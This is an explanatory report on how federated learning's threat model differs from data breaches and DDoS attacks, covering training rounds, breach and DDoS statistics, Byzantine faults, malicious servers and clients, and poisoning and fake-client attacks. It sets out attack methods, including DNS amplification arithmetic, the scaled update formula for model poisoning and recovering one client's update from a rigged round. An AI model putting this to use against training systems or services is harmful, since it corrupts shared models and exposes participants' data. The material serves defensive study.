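# How federated learning's threat model differs from data breaches and DDoS attacks

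## How federated learning works and what a threat model states

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate holders keep to themselves. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. The cycle then repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type and photograph makes good training data, but much of it is too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method for records they cannot pool.

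Most organisations plan their security around older threats such as data breaches and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In a data breach, someone discloses, alters or loses stored or transmitted data without authorisation. In a DDoS attack, many machines exhaust a service's capacity so that legitimate users cannot reach it. Federated learning removes the central store of raw data, the obvious target for a breach. It also lets many machines that the server's operator does not control help train the model. How far its threats differ from data breaches and DDoS attacks depends on what each party holds at each step of training.

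### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and training mostly repeats this step.

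In federated learning the clients, meaning the devices or organisations that hold the data, take these steps. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five stages:

1. The server selects some of the eligible clients. A phone might qualify only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
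3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update, the change that its data would make to the parameters.
4. The server collects and combines the updates. It may drop slow clients once enough others have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

For phones, the same survey gives typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

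The formula in stage 4 is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, which is a weighted mean of the clients' models:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the shared model after round $t$, $K$ is the number of clients taking part, and $k$ numbers them from 1 to $K$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, $n$ is the total across all $K$ clients, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ has at the end of its local training. It gets there by starting from the current shared model $w_t$ and repeating the step

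$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

in which $b$ is a batch of its own examples, $\ell(w; b)$ is the loss on that batch, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With $B$ examples in a batch and $E$ passes over the data, the client takes $E n_k / B$ steps. Its update is the difference $w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$. Because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, averaging the clients' models gives the same result as adding the weighted average of their updates to the old model.

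Suppose three hospitals train a model whose only parameter, $w$, is the length of stay, in days, that it predicts for every patient. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient at each hospital is $w$ minus that hospital's average stay. The shared model starts the round at $w = 2$, the learning rate is 0.5, and each hospital takes one step using all its data.

| Hospital | Patients | Average stay | Gradient | Update | Local model | Weight |
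|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 days | −2 | +1.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 300 | 1 day | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 600 | 3 days | −1 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The server computes 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.25. If the hospitals had pooled their records, the average stay would have been 2.5 days, and one step from 2 at the same learning rate would also have given 2.25. The hospitals therefore get the benefit of pooling without moving any records. But anyone who knows the starting model and the learning rate can calculate hospital A's average stay of 4 days from its update, so an update does contain information about the data behind it.

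With larger models and several local steps per round, federated training no longer matches pooled training exactly. McMahan and colleagues accepted this because sending models back and forth was the main constraint on phones, and extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with their baseline, in which clients computed one gradient per round. The averaging needs a common starting point, which stage 2 of the round supplies. When they trained two digit-recognition models on 600 images each from different random starting values, the average of the two was a bad model. When the two models started from the same values, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

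### Phones and institutions

Hospital B's update pulled the model down while the other two pulled it up because its patients go home sooner, not because it did anything wrong. Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed when every example is a separate random draw from the same source, and clients' data rarely meet that description. Avent and colleagues list several reasons: people write the same word with different strokes, some emoji are popular with one group and unknown in another, and one client may hold far more data than the next. Availability also adds bias, since phones mostly qualify for training at night, which comes at different times in different places. This variety matters for security because the server cannot look at the data to find out whether an odd update comes from an unusual client or a dishonest one.

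Federated systems come in two main forms. Cross-device systems train on very many personal devices, up to ten billion according to Avent and colleagues. The server samples a small fraction of them each round and cannot address a particular device. At least 5% of the sampled devices are expected to drop out before they finish. Each device will probably take part only once in training a given model. Cross-silo systems join a few organisations, typically between two and a hundred, though *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. Each organisation has a known identity, is almost always online and can take part in every round.

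Organizations that train a model together can also set terms by contract, while a phone owner negotiates no terms and can at most opt out. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes hospital networks whose members must align contracts and internal policies before a study across several sites can start. In those networks, the hospitals send their trained parameters to a cloud in Germany, where Apheris, which operates the networks, combines them. Apheris' *FEDERATED NETWORK* page describes contracts for a separate network of drug companies. Those contracts separate what members bring from what the project produces, and give the participating members ownership of the resulting model.

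Both forms are in use. Google trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on users' phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Japanese-language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days on Google's older system, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point in that period, 8.5 million contributed. Among institutions, the Cancer AI Alliance was in March 2026 testing eight research projects on de-identified clinical data from four American cancer centres, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four. Dana-Farber, another member, says the data come from more than one million patients.

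### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker knows, wants and can do. Without one, the claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning.

A threat model starts with the asset to be protected. In federated learning, this may be the clients' raw data, their updates, the finished model or the training process. The threat model then describes the attacker's position. Avent and colleagues distinguish four: a client device, the server, the engineers and analysts who receive trained models, and the rest of the world, which gets the model after its release. The attacker's capability is what they can do from that position. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it receives, while a malicious party breaks the protocol, for instance by sending a false update.

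An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing of these and may only be able to query the model. Grey-box attacks lie in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they let a defender test a system against the worst case.

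The attacker usually aims to violate one of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn the information. Integrity means that nobody changes data, or the behaviour of a system, without authorisation. Availability means that legitimate users have timely and reliable access to a service. Vassilev and colleagues apply all three to machine learning with some adjustment. They prefer the word "privacy" to "confidentiality", and include in it the extraction of training data from a finished model. They also count some poisoning, which corrupts a model through false data or false updates, as an attack on availability. A keyboard can therefore suffer an availability failure if its suggestions become useless, even while its servers answer every request.

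The last part of a threat model names the trusted parties, the people and components that the defender assumes will not attack. Avent and colleagues give an example of a precise threat model, in which an attacker can watch everything on the server without influencing it, controls up to a stated fraction of the clients, and cannot break the encryption. A privacy guarantee proved against that attacker may weaken if the attacker controls more clients than that.

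People often disagree about how safe federated learning is because they consider different assets and attacker positions. McMahan and colleagues argued that the method can reduce the attack surface from the device and the cloud to the device alone, though they acknowledged that clients must still place some trust in the server. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) points out that a federated system has more devices, models and transfers to defend, and that phone owners generally lack the security expertise and resources of organisations. The first argument concerns places where an attacker can find raw data. The second also covers places from which an attacker can interfere with training, and federated learning has more of these than a single data centre.

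Google's current system for Gboard makes users rely less on Google's conduct and more on the design of a chip. Phones no longer compute gradients, but upload encrypted training data instead. Only approved, publicly logged programs can decrypt the data, and only inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide their contents even from the machine's operator. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because they define the term by clients' control over their data rather than by where the computation happens. Avent and colleagues had advised against sending raw examples to such hardware, since a security failure would expose far more than one that revealed only gradients. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this type has known limitations, but the new system lets outsiders inspect the programs that run on the server,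 which the older system did not.

### A keyboard app and ten hospitals

This report uses two invented systems as examples. In the first, a company trains a next-word model for a keyboard app on a million phones, and its server picks 1,000 of them in each round. In the second, ten hospitals train a model that detects a disease in medical scans. All ten take part in every round under a contract, and an outside company runs the server. Both systems use the classic round, in which raw data stays with the client, and both encrypt their connections. Neither has any further protection unless stated otherwise.

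| Observer | Keyboard app | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The shared model, 1,000 individual updates per round, and the network addresses they came from. No typed text. | The shared model and ten individual updates per round, each from a hospital it can name. No scans. |
| Client | Its own text and update, and the shared model in the few rounds it joins. | Its own scans and update, and every version of the shared model. |
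| Network observer | Which addresses exchange data with the server, when, and how much. No contents. | The same, for ten fixed addresses on a regular schedule. |

The server has the widest view in both columns. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, would narrow that view. Google used such a protocol in its older Gboard system. A network observer could read the updates in transit if they were not encrypted.

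No client receives another client's update, but a hospital can learn something about the others because it sees the model before and after each round. In the worked example, hospital A sees the parameter change from 2 to 2.25. If it knows the total number of patients, it can subtract its own contribution of 0.1 and conclude that B and C together contributed 0.15. With ten hospitals, the remainder would combine the contributions of the other nine. A phone that joins one round in a thousand can seldom make this comparison, because it rarely receives two consecutive models.

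After training, the keyboard model goes out to all million phones, including those that never contributed, and anyone with full control of a phone can examine the model's parameters. If the hospitals keep their model among themselves, each has less to fear from outsiders, and the other hospitals become the more important threat.

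## What a data breach and a DDoS attack assume

The hospitals and the keyboard company had security teams before they adopted federated learning. Those teams planned for outsiders who steal records or block a service, and they chose tools suited to how such attacks usually work.

### The course of a data breach

A criminal group that wants one hospital's patient records first needs a way into the hospital's systems. It might scan the internet for a web server or remote-access gateway with a known software flaw that the hospital has not fixed. It might send employees a phishing message, which tricks them into typing their passwords on a fake page. Or it might use pretexting, such as calling the help desk, posing as a doctor who has lost her phone, and persuading someone to reset her account.

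The group can also buy access. *Verizon DBIR* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article on the yearly Data Breach Investigations Report by the telecommunications company Verizon, describes the trade. Malicious programs called infostealers collect passwords, and brokers sell them to ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had suffered it in the 95 days before the attack.

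The first machine rarely holds the records, so the intruders search it for the credentials of other accounts, log in to more machines, and continue until they control an administrator's account. Security teams call the spread from machine to machine lateral movement, and the climb to more powerful accounts privilege escalation. Verizon's full *2026 DBIR* (2026) examined a set of incidents with enough detail to reconstruct the techniques, and in 20% of them intruders had copied login secrets from the memory of a Windows process. Fast patching may keep the group out of the hospital, but according to the report, software patches would hinder only about 10% of the known techniques used once the group is inside, while tighter limits on what each account may do would hinder about 65%.

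With an administrator's account, the intruders can open the patient database, compress the records and send them to their own machine. A ransomware gang often then encrypts the hospital's copies and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the stolen records private.

A ransom note reveals a breach immediately. Without one, the breach may go unnoticed until a monitoring tool flags an odd login or the stolen records turn up for sale. Investigators then work backwards through the logs to find out which account the intruders used, what they opened and when they arrived.

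### Verizon's figures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. According to its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), Verizon examined more than 31,000 incidents in that period, more than 22,000 of which were breaches. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. European data-protection law also counts the alteration or loss of data as a breach.

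Excluding breaches that began with an error or an insider's misuse of access, 31% of the breaches began with intruders exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Another 16% began with phishing, 13% with stolen or guessed credentials, and 6% with pretexting. Credentials had been the most common way in the previous year, at 22%, but part of the drop is because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. Without that change, the share for credentials would have been 16%. Intruders also use credentials after they get in, and Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches.

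Third parties, such as software suppliers and cloud hosts, played a part in 48% of breaches, compared with 30% the year before.

Defenders patched more slowly in 2025 than in the previous year. Verizon tracked flaws that the US government's cybersecurity agency lists as known to be exploited by attackers. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. They also had more to fix, since the median organisation faced 16 such flaws, up from 11. Regardless of the year or the number of flaws, 60% to 70% were still open a week after detection.

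These numbers come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, rather than a random sample of organisations. Verizon added contributors this year and collected more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns, so its record total does not show that breaches have become more common. The added data may also have raised ransomware's 48% share.

### Three ways to exhaust a service

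A DDoS attacker can disrupt a service without breaking into the target's systems. Of the 5,514 DDoS incidents in Verizon's data, three involved a confirmed disclosure of data. The attacker needs traffic, which usually comes from a botnet, a network of infected devices that someone else controls without their owners' knowledge. Customers can rent a botnet. *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes services with subscription plans, free trials and control panels with preconfigured settings.

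A volumetric attack fills the victim's internet connection. If a hospital's connection carries 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) and 5 Gbps of junk arrives, most legitimate traffic never gets through. Attackers can multiply their sending capacity through reflection and amplification, often using the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The attacker sends a short query to a DNS server that answers anyone, but lists the victim's address as the sender's. The underlying protocol, UDP, has no opening handshake that would expose the forgery, so the server sends its much longer reply to the victim.

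Take a query of 60 bytes that draws a reply of 3,000 bytes:

$$\text{amplification factor} = \frac{\text{size of reply}}{\text{size of query}} = \frac{3000}{60} = 50$$

An attacker who sends 1 Gbps of these queries, or about 2.1 million per second, directs 50 Gbps at the victim. If the queries are spread over 10,000 servers, each server receives roughly 208 per second and sends 5 Mbps of replies, which its operator may never notice. The victim receives packets from 10,000 legitimate machines, and none of the packets carries the attacker's address. Some protocols amplify more. Cloudflare (2026), which carries web traffic and sells DDoS protection, reported that servers using a directory protocol called CLDAP send replies tens to hundreds of times larger than the query.

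A protocol attack exhausts the resources of equipment that tracks connections. In the best-known version, the attacker sends the first message of the handshake that opens a connection but never completes the handshake. The server reserves memory for each half-open connection while it waits. Help Net Security, reporting data from the security company Netscout, notes that firewalls and load balancers can run out of resources this way before the network link is full.

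In an application-layer attack, the attacker sends valid requests to the service. A search in the hospital's appointment system takes only a few hundred bytes to send, but the server may have to run a slow database query to answer it. Enough searches can stop the system while the network stays nearly idle.

### Cloudflare's figures and the Aisuru botnet

In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks, a category that includes packet floods but not web request floods (Cloudflare, 2026). The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) gives 13.2 million for the second quarter and 10.0 million for the first. Of the third-quarter attacks, 96% ended within ten minutes and 98% stayed under 1 gigabit per second (Gbps). Only 251 exceeded 1,000 Gbps, compared with 805 in the second quarter. Cloudflare also blocked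 14.4 trillion web requests that it classed as DDoS traffic.

Cloudflare has a commercial reason to present the threat as large, and it cites how short attacks are to argue for the automatic protection it sells. Its totals also depend on what it counts as one attack. For the first half of 2026, it reported 23.2 million network-layer attacks, while Netscout, which also sells DDoS protection, recorded 9.1 million DDoS attacks of all kinds. Verizon puts the median attack of recent years at between 4.2 and 6 Gbps, far larger than nearly all the attacks Cloudflare counted. The companies agree that most attacks are short, and half of those in Verizon's data lasted less than nine minutes.

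The largest DDoS attack on record reached 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) dates it to November 2025, but Arelion (2026), which runs a large internet backbone, dates it to December. The record appears to stand, since Cloudflare reported no larger attack for the first nine months of 2026.

Cloudflare attributed the attack to Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf, botnets made up largely of home devices such as routers, cameras and Android television boxes. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) puts Aisuru's size at one to four million devices, while Arelion puts it at more than 500,000. When police acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets in March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice counted just over three million devices across all four (*Authorities disrupt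 world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, 2026). Kimwolf accounted for about two million of those, so the upper end of Cloudflare's range looks too high for Aisuru alone. The security company Qrator Labs was tracking a larger botnet, with 13.5 million devices (TechRadar, *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*, 2026).

The police operation in the United States, Canada and Germany seized the domains and servers that the operators used to send commands. In May, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity, Canadian police arrested a man from Ottawa on suspicion of running Kimwolf. Cloudflare suggests that this pressure explains the drop in attacks above 1 Tbps in the third quarter. But the link is uncertain, because the number of such attacks had risen from 130 in the first quarter to 805 in the second, just after the seizures. Seizing a command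 server does not repair the infected devices, and other criminals can take them over. Cloudflare has already named two new botnets, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot.

### Five premises and the cases that strain them

Breaches and DDoS attacks differ in method, but defenders tend to approach both with the same five premises.

| Premise | Data breach | DDoS attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker lacks authorisation. | An intruder has no right to the account or the records. | A sender has no genuine business with the service. |
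| The asset sits in a known place. | A database or file store. | A server, connection or firewall. |
| The harm is copying or exhaustion. | Records reach the wrong people. | Capacity runs out. |
| The event has a time and leaves a trace. | Logins, opened files, outgoing data. | A jump in traffic. |
| Operators can restore the service. | Shut the intruder out and rebuild from backups. | Filter the traffic or wait for it to stop. |

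None of them holds without exception, and security teams have worked with the exceptions for decades.

Verizon found that insiders, who have authorised access, were behind 12% of all breaches and 19% of those in healthcare, although many of these cases were mistakes or careless shortcuts. A nurse who looks up her neighbour's diagnosis uses an account that the hospital gave her for her work. Thieves with stolen passwords also look like authorised users. In an application-layer flood, each request may be one that any visitor is free to make, and a popular news story can bring a similar rush of real visitors. Defenders respond by giving each account only the access its holder needs, watching for unusual behaviour, and limiting how many requests one source can make. These defences rely on a weaker assumption, that someone can describe proper use in advance. A hospital can list the records a nurse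 needs, but in federated learning it cannot specify what another hospital's updates should look like, because it never sees that hospital's data.

Supply-chain attacks make it harder to say where the asset is. In the SolarWinds case, attackers hid a back door in a supplier's software, and customers installed it themselves. Thieves used stolen accounts to reach data that customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, had stored there. The intruders at the retailer Target entered through a supplier's network connection. In a more recent campaign, attackers took access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer-management platform Salesforce, and used them to copy customers' data from Salesforce. A victim of such an attack may have had no intruder on its own network.

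DDoS attackers can also make their target hard to locate. In carpet bombing, which Netscout saw in 4.54% of attacks in the first half of 2026, they spread traffic over many addresses in a network so that no single address receives enough to raise an alarm. Some floods have also disabled parts of routers and cut off customers who weren't targets. Still, in each of these cases investigators can eventually name the supplier, database or router involved. Verizon traces many of the cloud incidents to ordinary faults, such as accounts that had no second login step or had more access than they needed. The third-party companies that Verizon examined took almost eight months to resolve half of their weak passwords and excessive permissions.

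Copying and exhaustion leave out alteration, the loss of integrity. Ransomware combines the first two, since a gang can steal records and lock them in the same attack. The SolarWinds attackers instead altered a program that customers trusted. The standard defense against alteration is to compare a file with a copy known to be good, often using a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and the supplier's digital signature. This check failed at SolarWinds because the attackers made their change before the company signed the software. The check also requires a correct version, which doesn't exist for a model still in training.

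The start and end of an attack are easiest to identify in a flood, and the record attack began and ended within 35 seconds. Slower attacks are harder to time. Qrator recorded a bot attack on an online shop that lasted more than two weeks and produced about 178 million requests, an average of at most about 150 per second. Tracing the traffic may also lead to the wrong people, such as the operators of the DNS servers in an amplification attack or the owners of infected television boxes.

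A breach can have an even less definite beginning, such as a password leaked months earlier. Verizon found that intruders now rely more on the remote-access and desktop-sharing tools that employees use, and less on hacking tools that defenders have learned to detect. Their logins appear in the logs but look like anyone else's. Verizon's data do not measure how often a breach leaves no usable trace, because they include only breaches that somebody found and confirmed.

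Restoration is easiest after a DDoS attack, although Cloudflare warns that a short burst can cause routing faults and application failures that take hours or days to clear. After a breach, the hospital can replace passwords and rebuild its servers, but it cannot replace the stolen diagnoses or make them secret again. To rebuild safely, it also needs logs that show when the intruders got in. If they arrived on 3 March and the hospital restores a backup from 10 March, it may restore their back door along with the patient records.

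## Attackers who are legitimate participants

A hospital in the federation has an account, a contract and a duty to send updates. A phone with the keyboard app is allowed to take part whenever the server selects it. If either becomes malicious, it already has the access that an intruder would need to steal. Computer scientists have studied untrustworthy participants since the early 1980s, and much of the vocabulary of federated security comes from that work.

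### Traitorous generals and secret inputs

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals communicate only by messenger and must agree whether to attack or retreat, but some may be traitors. The loyal generals need a procedure that leads them all to the same plan and prevents a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. The traitors "may do anything they wish", including telling different generals different things. The story represents a practical problem in computer systems, where a faulty component may send conflicting information to different parts of the system. Engineers now call a component Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, whether because of a fault or an attack.

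Three generals who exchange only spoken messages cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to obey the order he received, in case the commander is loyal. Lieutenant 2 has to do the same, so a treacherous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Lamport and colleagues proved that with spoken messages, at least $3m + 1$ generals are needed to cope with $m$ traitors. With signed messages that nobody can forge, a solution exists for any number of traitors.

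An honest federated learning server sends every client the same model, so agreement is easy, but that model can still be a bad one. In the Byzantine generals problem, Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad plan, but suggested that a majority vote or a median would keep a few traitors from deciding the outcome. Many aggregation rules still rely on an honest majority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, assumes that attackers control fewer than half the clients, because a malicious majority could define what the server takes for normal behaviour. Signatures prove which hospital sent an update, but they help less than they do among the generals because a hospital can sign a false update. Lamport's proofs also depend on counting the generals, and a count of clients is unreliable if one attacker can pose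 as a thousand phones.

In secure multi-party computation, a field Andrew Yao started in the 1980s, parties compute an agreed result while keeping their inputs secret from each other. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al.) explains that they use cryptography to imitate a trusted outsider who collects the inputs, computes the result and reveals nothing else. Three hospitals could learn the average stay across all their patients this way without sharing their own figures. Cryptographers in this field distinguish honest-but-curious parties from malicious ones, and federated learning has adopted both terms.

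Secure aggregation applies the idea to a sum of updates. It hides the inputs, but standard versions do not check them. In the earlier three-hospital example, hospital A could submit an update of +1,000 instead of +1.0. The protocol would add it correctly, and the shared model would predict a stay of about 102 days.

### What each party can see, change and want

| Position | Sees | Can change | Likely aim |
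|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every update in every round | Nothing | Learn about clients' data |
| Malicious server | The same | Who takes part, which model they receive, how updates combine | Expose a client's data or skew the model |
| Compromised client | Its own data and the models it receives | Its data or its update | Damage the model or plant a backdoor |
| Fake clients | The models they receive | Their updates and the apparent number of participants | The same, at lower cost |
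| Colluding parties | Everything their members see | Everything their members can change | Evade detection or isolate one client's data |
| Network observer | Addresses, times and volumes | Delivery, by delaying or blocking traffic | Learn who takes part or interrupt training |
| User of the finished model | Its answers, and sometimes its parameters | Their own queries | Extract training data, or fool or copy the model |

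An honest-but-curious server is hard to notice because it follows the training protocol. An employee of the company that runs the hospitals' server could save the updates and study them months later. Secure aggregation would prevent this, but only four of the nine industry platforms listed in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) support it.

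A malicious server can also interfere with how updates are combined. It might drop honest clients' updates, alter them, or give extra weight to clients that cooperate with it (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026, *PRoVEFL*). Kairouz and colleagues add that the server chooses who takes part in each round, so it can invent clients or favor devices it knows are compromised. Suppose the keyboard company's server fills a round with one real phone and 999 simulated ones. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, but the server already knows 999 of them and can subtract those to get the real phone's update. The phone's owner could hardly notice, because phones can contact each other only through the server.

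Kairouz and colleagues point out that a well-known company that did this would risk its reputation and perhaps prosecution. An intruder who had taken over its server would risk less. Designers disagree about how much of this to defend against. Of the 16 earlier systems that Kasyap and colleagues compare with their own, half account for a malicious server and malicious clients at the same time.

Federated learning gives every client some of the control over the model that belongs to the developer and its suppliers in central training. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classes sending malicious updates as "model control", alongside planting hidden behaviour directly in a model's parameters. Someone who has broken into a phone can write any update they like. An attacker who can only influence the phone's data, for instance by typing nonsense into the keyboard, has to let the real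 training program turn that data into an update. A hospital receives every version of the model, so it can also adjust its attack from round to round.

Collusion lets parties learn things that none of them could learn alone. In the three-hospital example, hospital A could work out that B and C together had contributed 0.15 to the model. If B tells A that it contributed −0.15, A knows that C contributed 0.30, and neither A nor B has broken the training protocol.

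Malicious clients can also coordinate their false updates. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) gave a group of malicious clients their own coordinating server, much like a botnet's command server. The clients send their updates to this server first. It uses the honest versions to estimate what other clients are probably sending, simulates the real server's defence, and adjusts the false updates until they pass. The clients never need to contact each other. Shaaban and colleagues overstate the gap in existing defences when they argue that common ones assume attackers act alone. *Compression Footprints* and *OptiGradTrust* (2025), which proposes another defence, both include coordinated attackers in their threat models.

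The network observer and the model's user take no part in training. Encryption hides the updates from an observer, but regular traffic from a hospital may still reveal that it has joined a study. Users differ in how much they can see. Kairouz and colleagues note that a person with only partial control of a device may be limited to querying the model. The company's analysts may see more than even a person with full control of a device, such as several models trained with different settings.

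### An infected phone in a flood and in a training round

If malware infects a phone that runs the keyboard app, the criminal who controls the phone could rent it out for DDoS attacks or use it to attack the federated training.

In a DDoS flood, what matters about each phone is how much traffic it sends, and the contents of the packets hardly matter. If each phone sends 1 megabit per second, 1,000 phones can fill a hospital's 1-gigabit connection. If the hospital's provider filters out half of the phones, it removes half of the traffic.

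During training, the attacker's phone waits until the server picks it and then sends one update. The update contains no more data than an honest one, so a tool that monitors traffic for surges would not detect it. The harm comes from the values in the update. Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 2, and the attacker wants it to be 10. The phone reports an update of +8,000. If the server gives 1,000 phones equal weight and the honest updates cancel out, the average is +8 and the parameter becomes 10. The server could reject such a large update, but the attacker could then send smaller false ones.

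The phone also resembles the nurse who looks up her neighbour's diagnosis, since both use access they were given. But the nurse knows what she is doing, and her employer can check which records she opened. The phone's owner probably doesn't know that the phone is misbehaving. A dishonest researcher at one of the ten hospitals is closer to an ordinary insider, with a name, an employer and a contract, but only her own hospital can examine the scans she used.

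### How many phones can an attacker control?

Many published attacks need a large share of the clients to be malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that such shares are unrealistic for attacks that aim to make a model generally worse. The studies it reviewed had assumed 20% to 50% of clients were compromised. For systems with many phones, it proposed limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each device, while a data poisoner only has to influence what the device trains on.

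The main example is Gboard, which has about a billion installations. To control 25% of them, an attacker would need 250 million Android devices. At about $25 per phone, the hardware alone would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker would also have to remove each phone's built-in restrictions to change the updates it sends. Renting a botnet is cheaper, and an attacker might build one by compromising a popular app, but the phones would have to evade antivirus software and pass device attestation, which checks that a device and its software are genuine. Engineers would also have to keep the malicious code working each time the company changed its training program.

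Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with such a botnet could make more money by using it to steal passwords, commit bank or advertising fraud, or demand ransoms. An attacker who only wanted the keyboard to make bad suggestions could change the app on the infected phones directly.

Random selection limits the attacker further. If a fraction $p$ of all clients is malicious and the server picks $n$ at random from a large population, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is

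$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.0001$ (0.01%) and $n = 50$, this gives 0.005, or one round in 200. In the invented keyboard app, which picks 1,000 phones per round, an attacker would appear in about one round in ten, but as one phone among 1,000 rather than one among 50. In both cases, attackers send 0.01% of the updates on average. Honest clients can repair some of the damage in rounds without attackers. In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, models trained with plain averaging lost at most ten percentage points of accuracy at the shares of attackers they consider practical.

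Those shares are informed judgements that Shejwalkar and colleagues based on surveys of the field and discussions with experts, not on a count of compromised clients in a running system. Two of the four worked at Google, so they knew a large deployment unusually well but also had a stake in its reputation. The size of a known botnet does not show how many of its devices run the keyboard. Kimwolf's two million devices would equal 0.2% of a billion installations, well above both limits, if all of them ran it, but many were television boxes. If only 1% ran it, the share would be 0.002%.

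The cost argument also weakens quickly for smaller apps, because an attacker pays per phone and needs fewer phones to control the same percentage. Our invented app has a million phones, so controlling 0.01% of them takes 100 phones, or $2,500 at $25 each. Controlling 1% would cost $250,000, which a rival company might be able to afford. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves suggest that a competitor could profit from a small loss of accuracy, which the victim might never notice because it has no better model for comparison.

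Chen and colleagues support the argument about random selection with a smaller example. If a server picks ten of 100 clients in each round and an attack needs at least four of those ten to be malicious, the attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of success in a given round. A particular client has a 0.001% chance of being picked five times in a row. Yet in their own tests they treat having 1% to 10% of clients malicious as practical, which is 100 to 1,000 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning.

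### Fake clients

These costs assume that the attacker needs real phones. Cao and Gong (2022) replied in *MPAF* that software can imitate them. One computer can run many copies of an Android emulator, a program that behaves like a phone. The attacker fully controls each copy and has no antivirus software to evade. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

Fake phones have no users and so no real typing to learn from, which earlier attacks had relied on to produce plausible updates. Cao and Gong designed an attack that needs only the shared model. The attacker chooses a bad model $w'$, for example one with random parameters, and in round $t$ each fake client sends

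$$g^t = \lambda\,(w' - w^t)$$

where $w^t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ is a large number. The earlier example of one infected phone follows this formula, with $w' = 10$, $w^t = 2$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$. Because all fake clients pull towards the same $w'$ in every round, their efforts add up instead of cancelling out.

In Cao and Gong's experiments with 1,000 genuine clients, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model to random guessing on three datasets when the server used plain averaging. That result depends on the server accepting huge updates, which Cao and Gong produced by setting the scaling factor $\lambda$ to one million. When the server instead discarded the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, 100 fake clients still cut accuracy by 32% on a dataset of shopping records.

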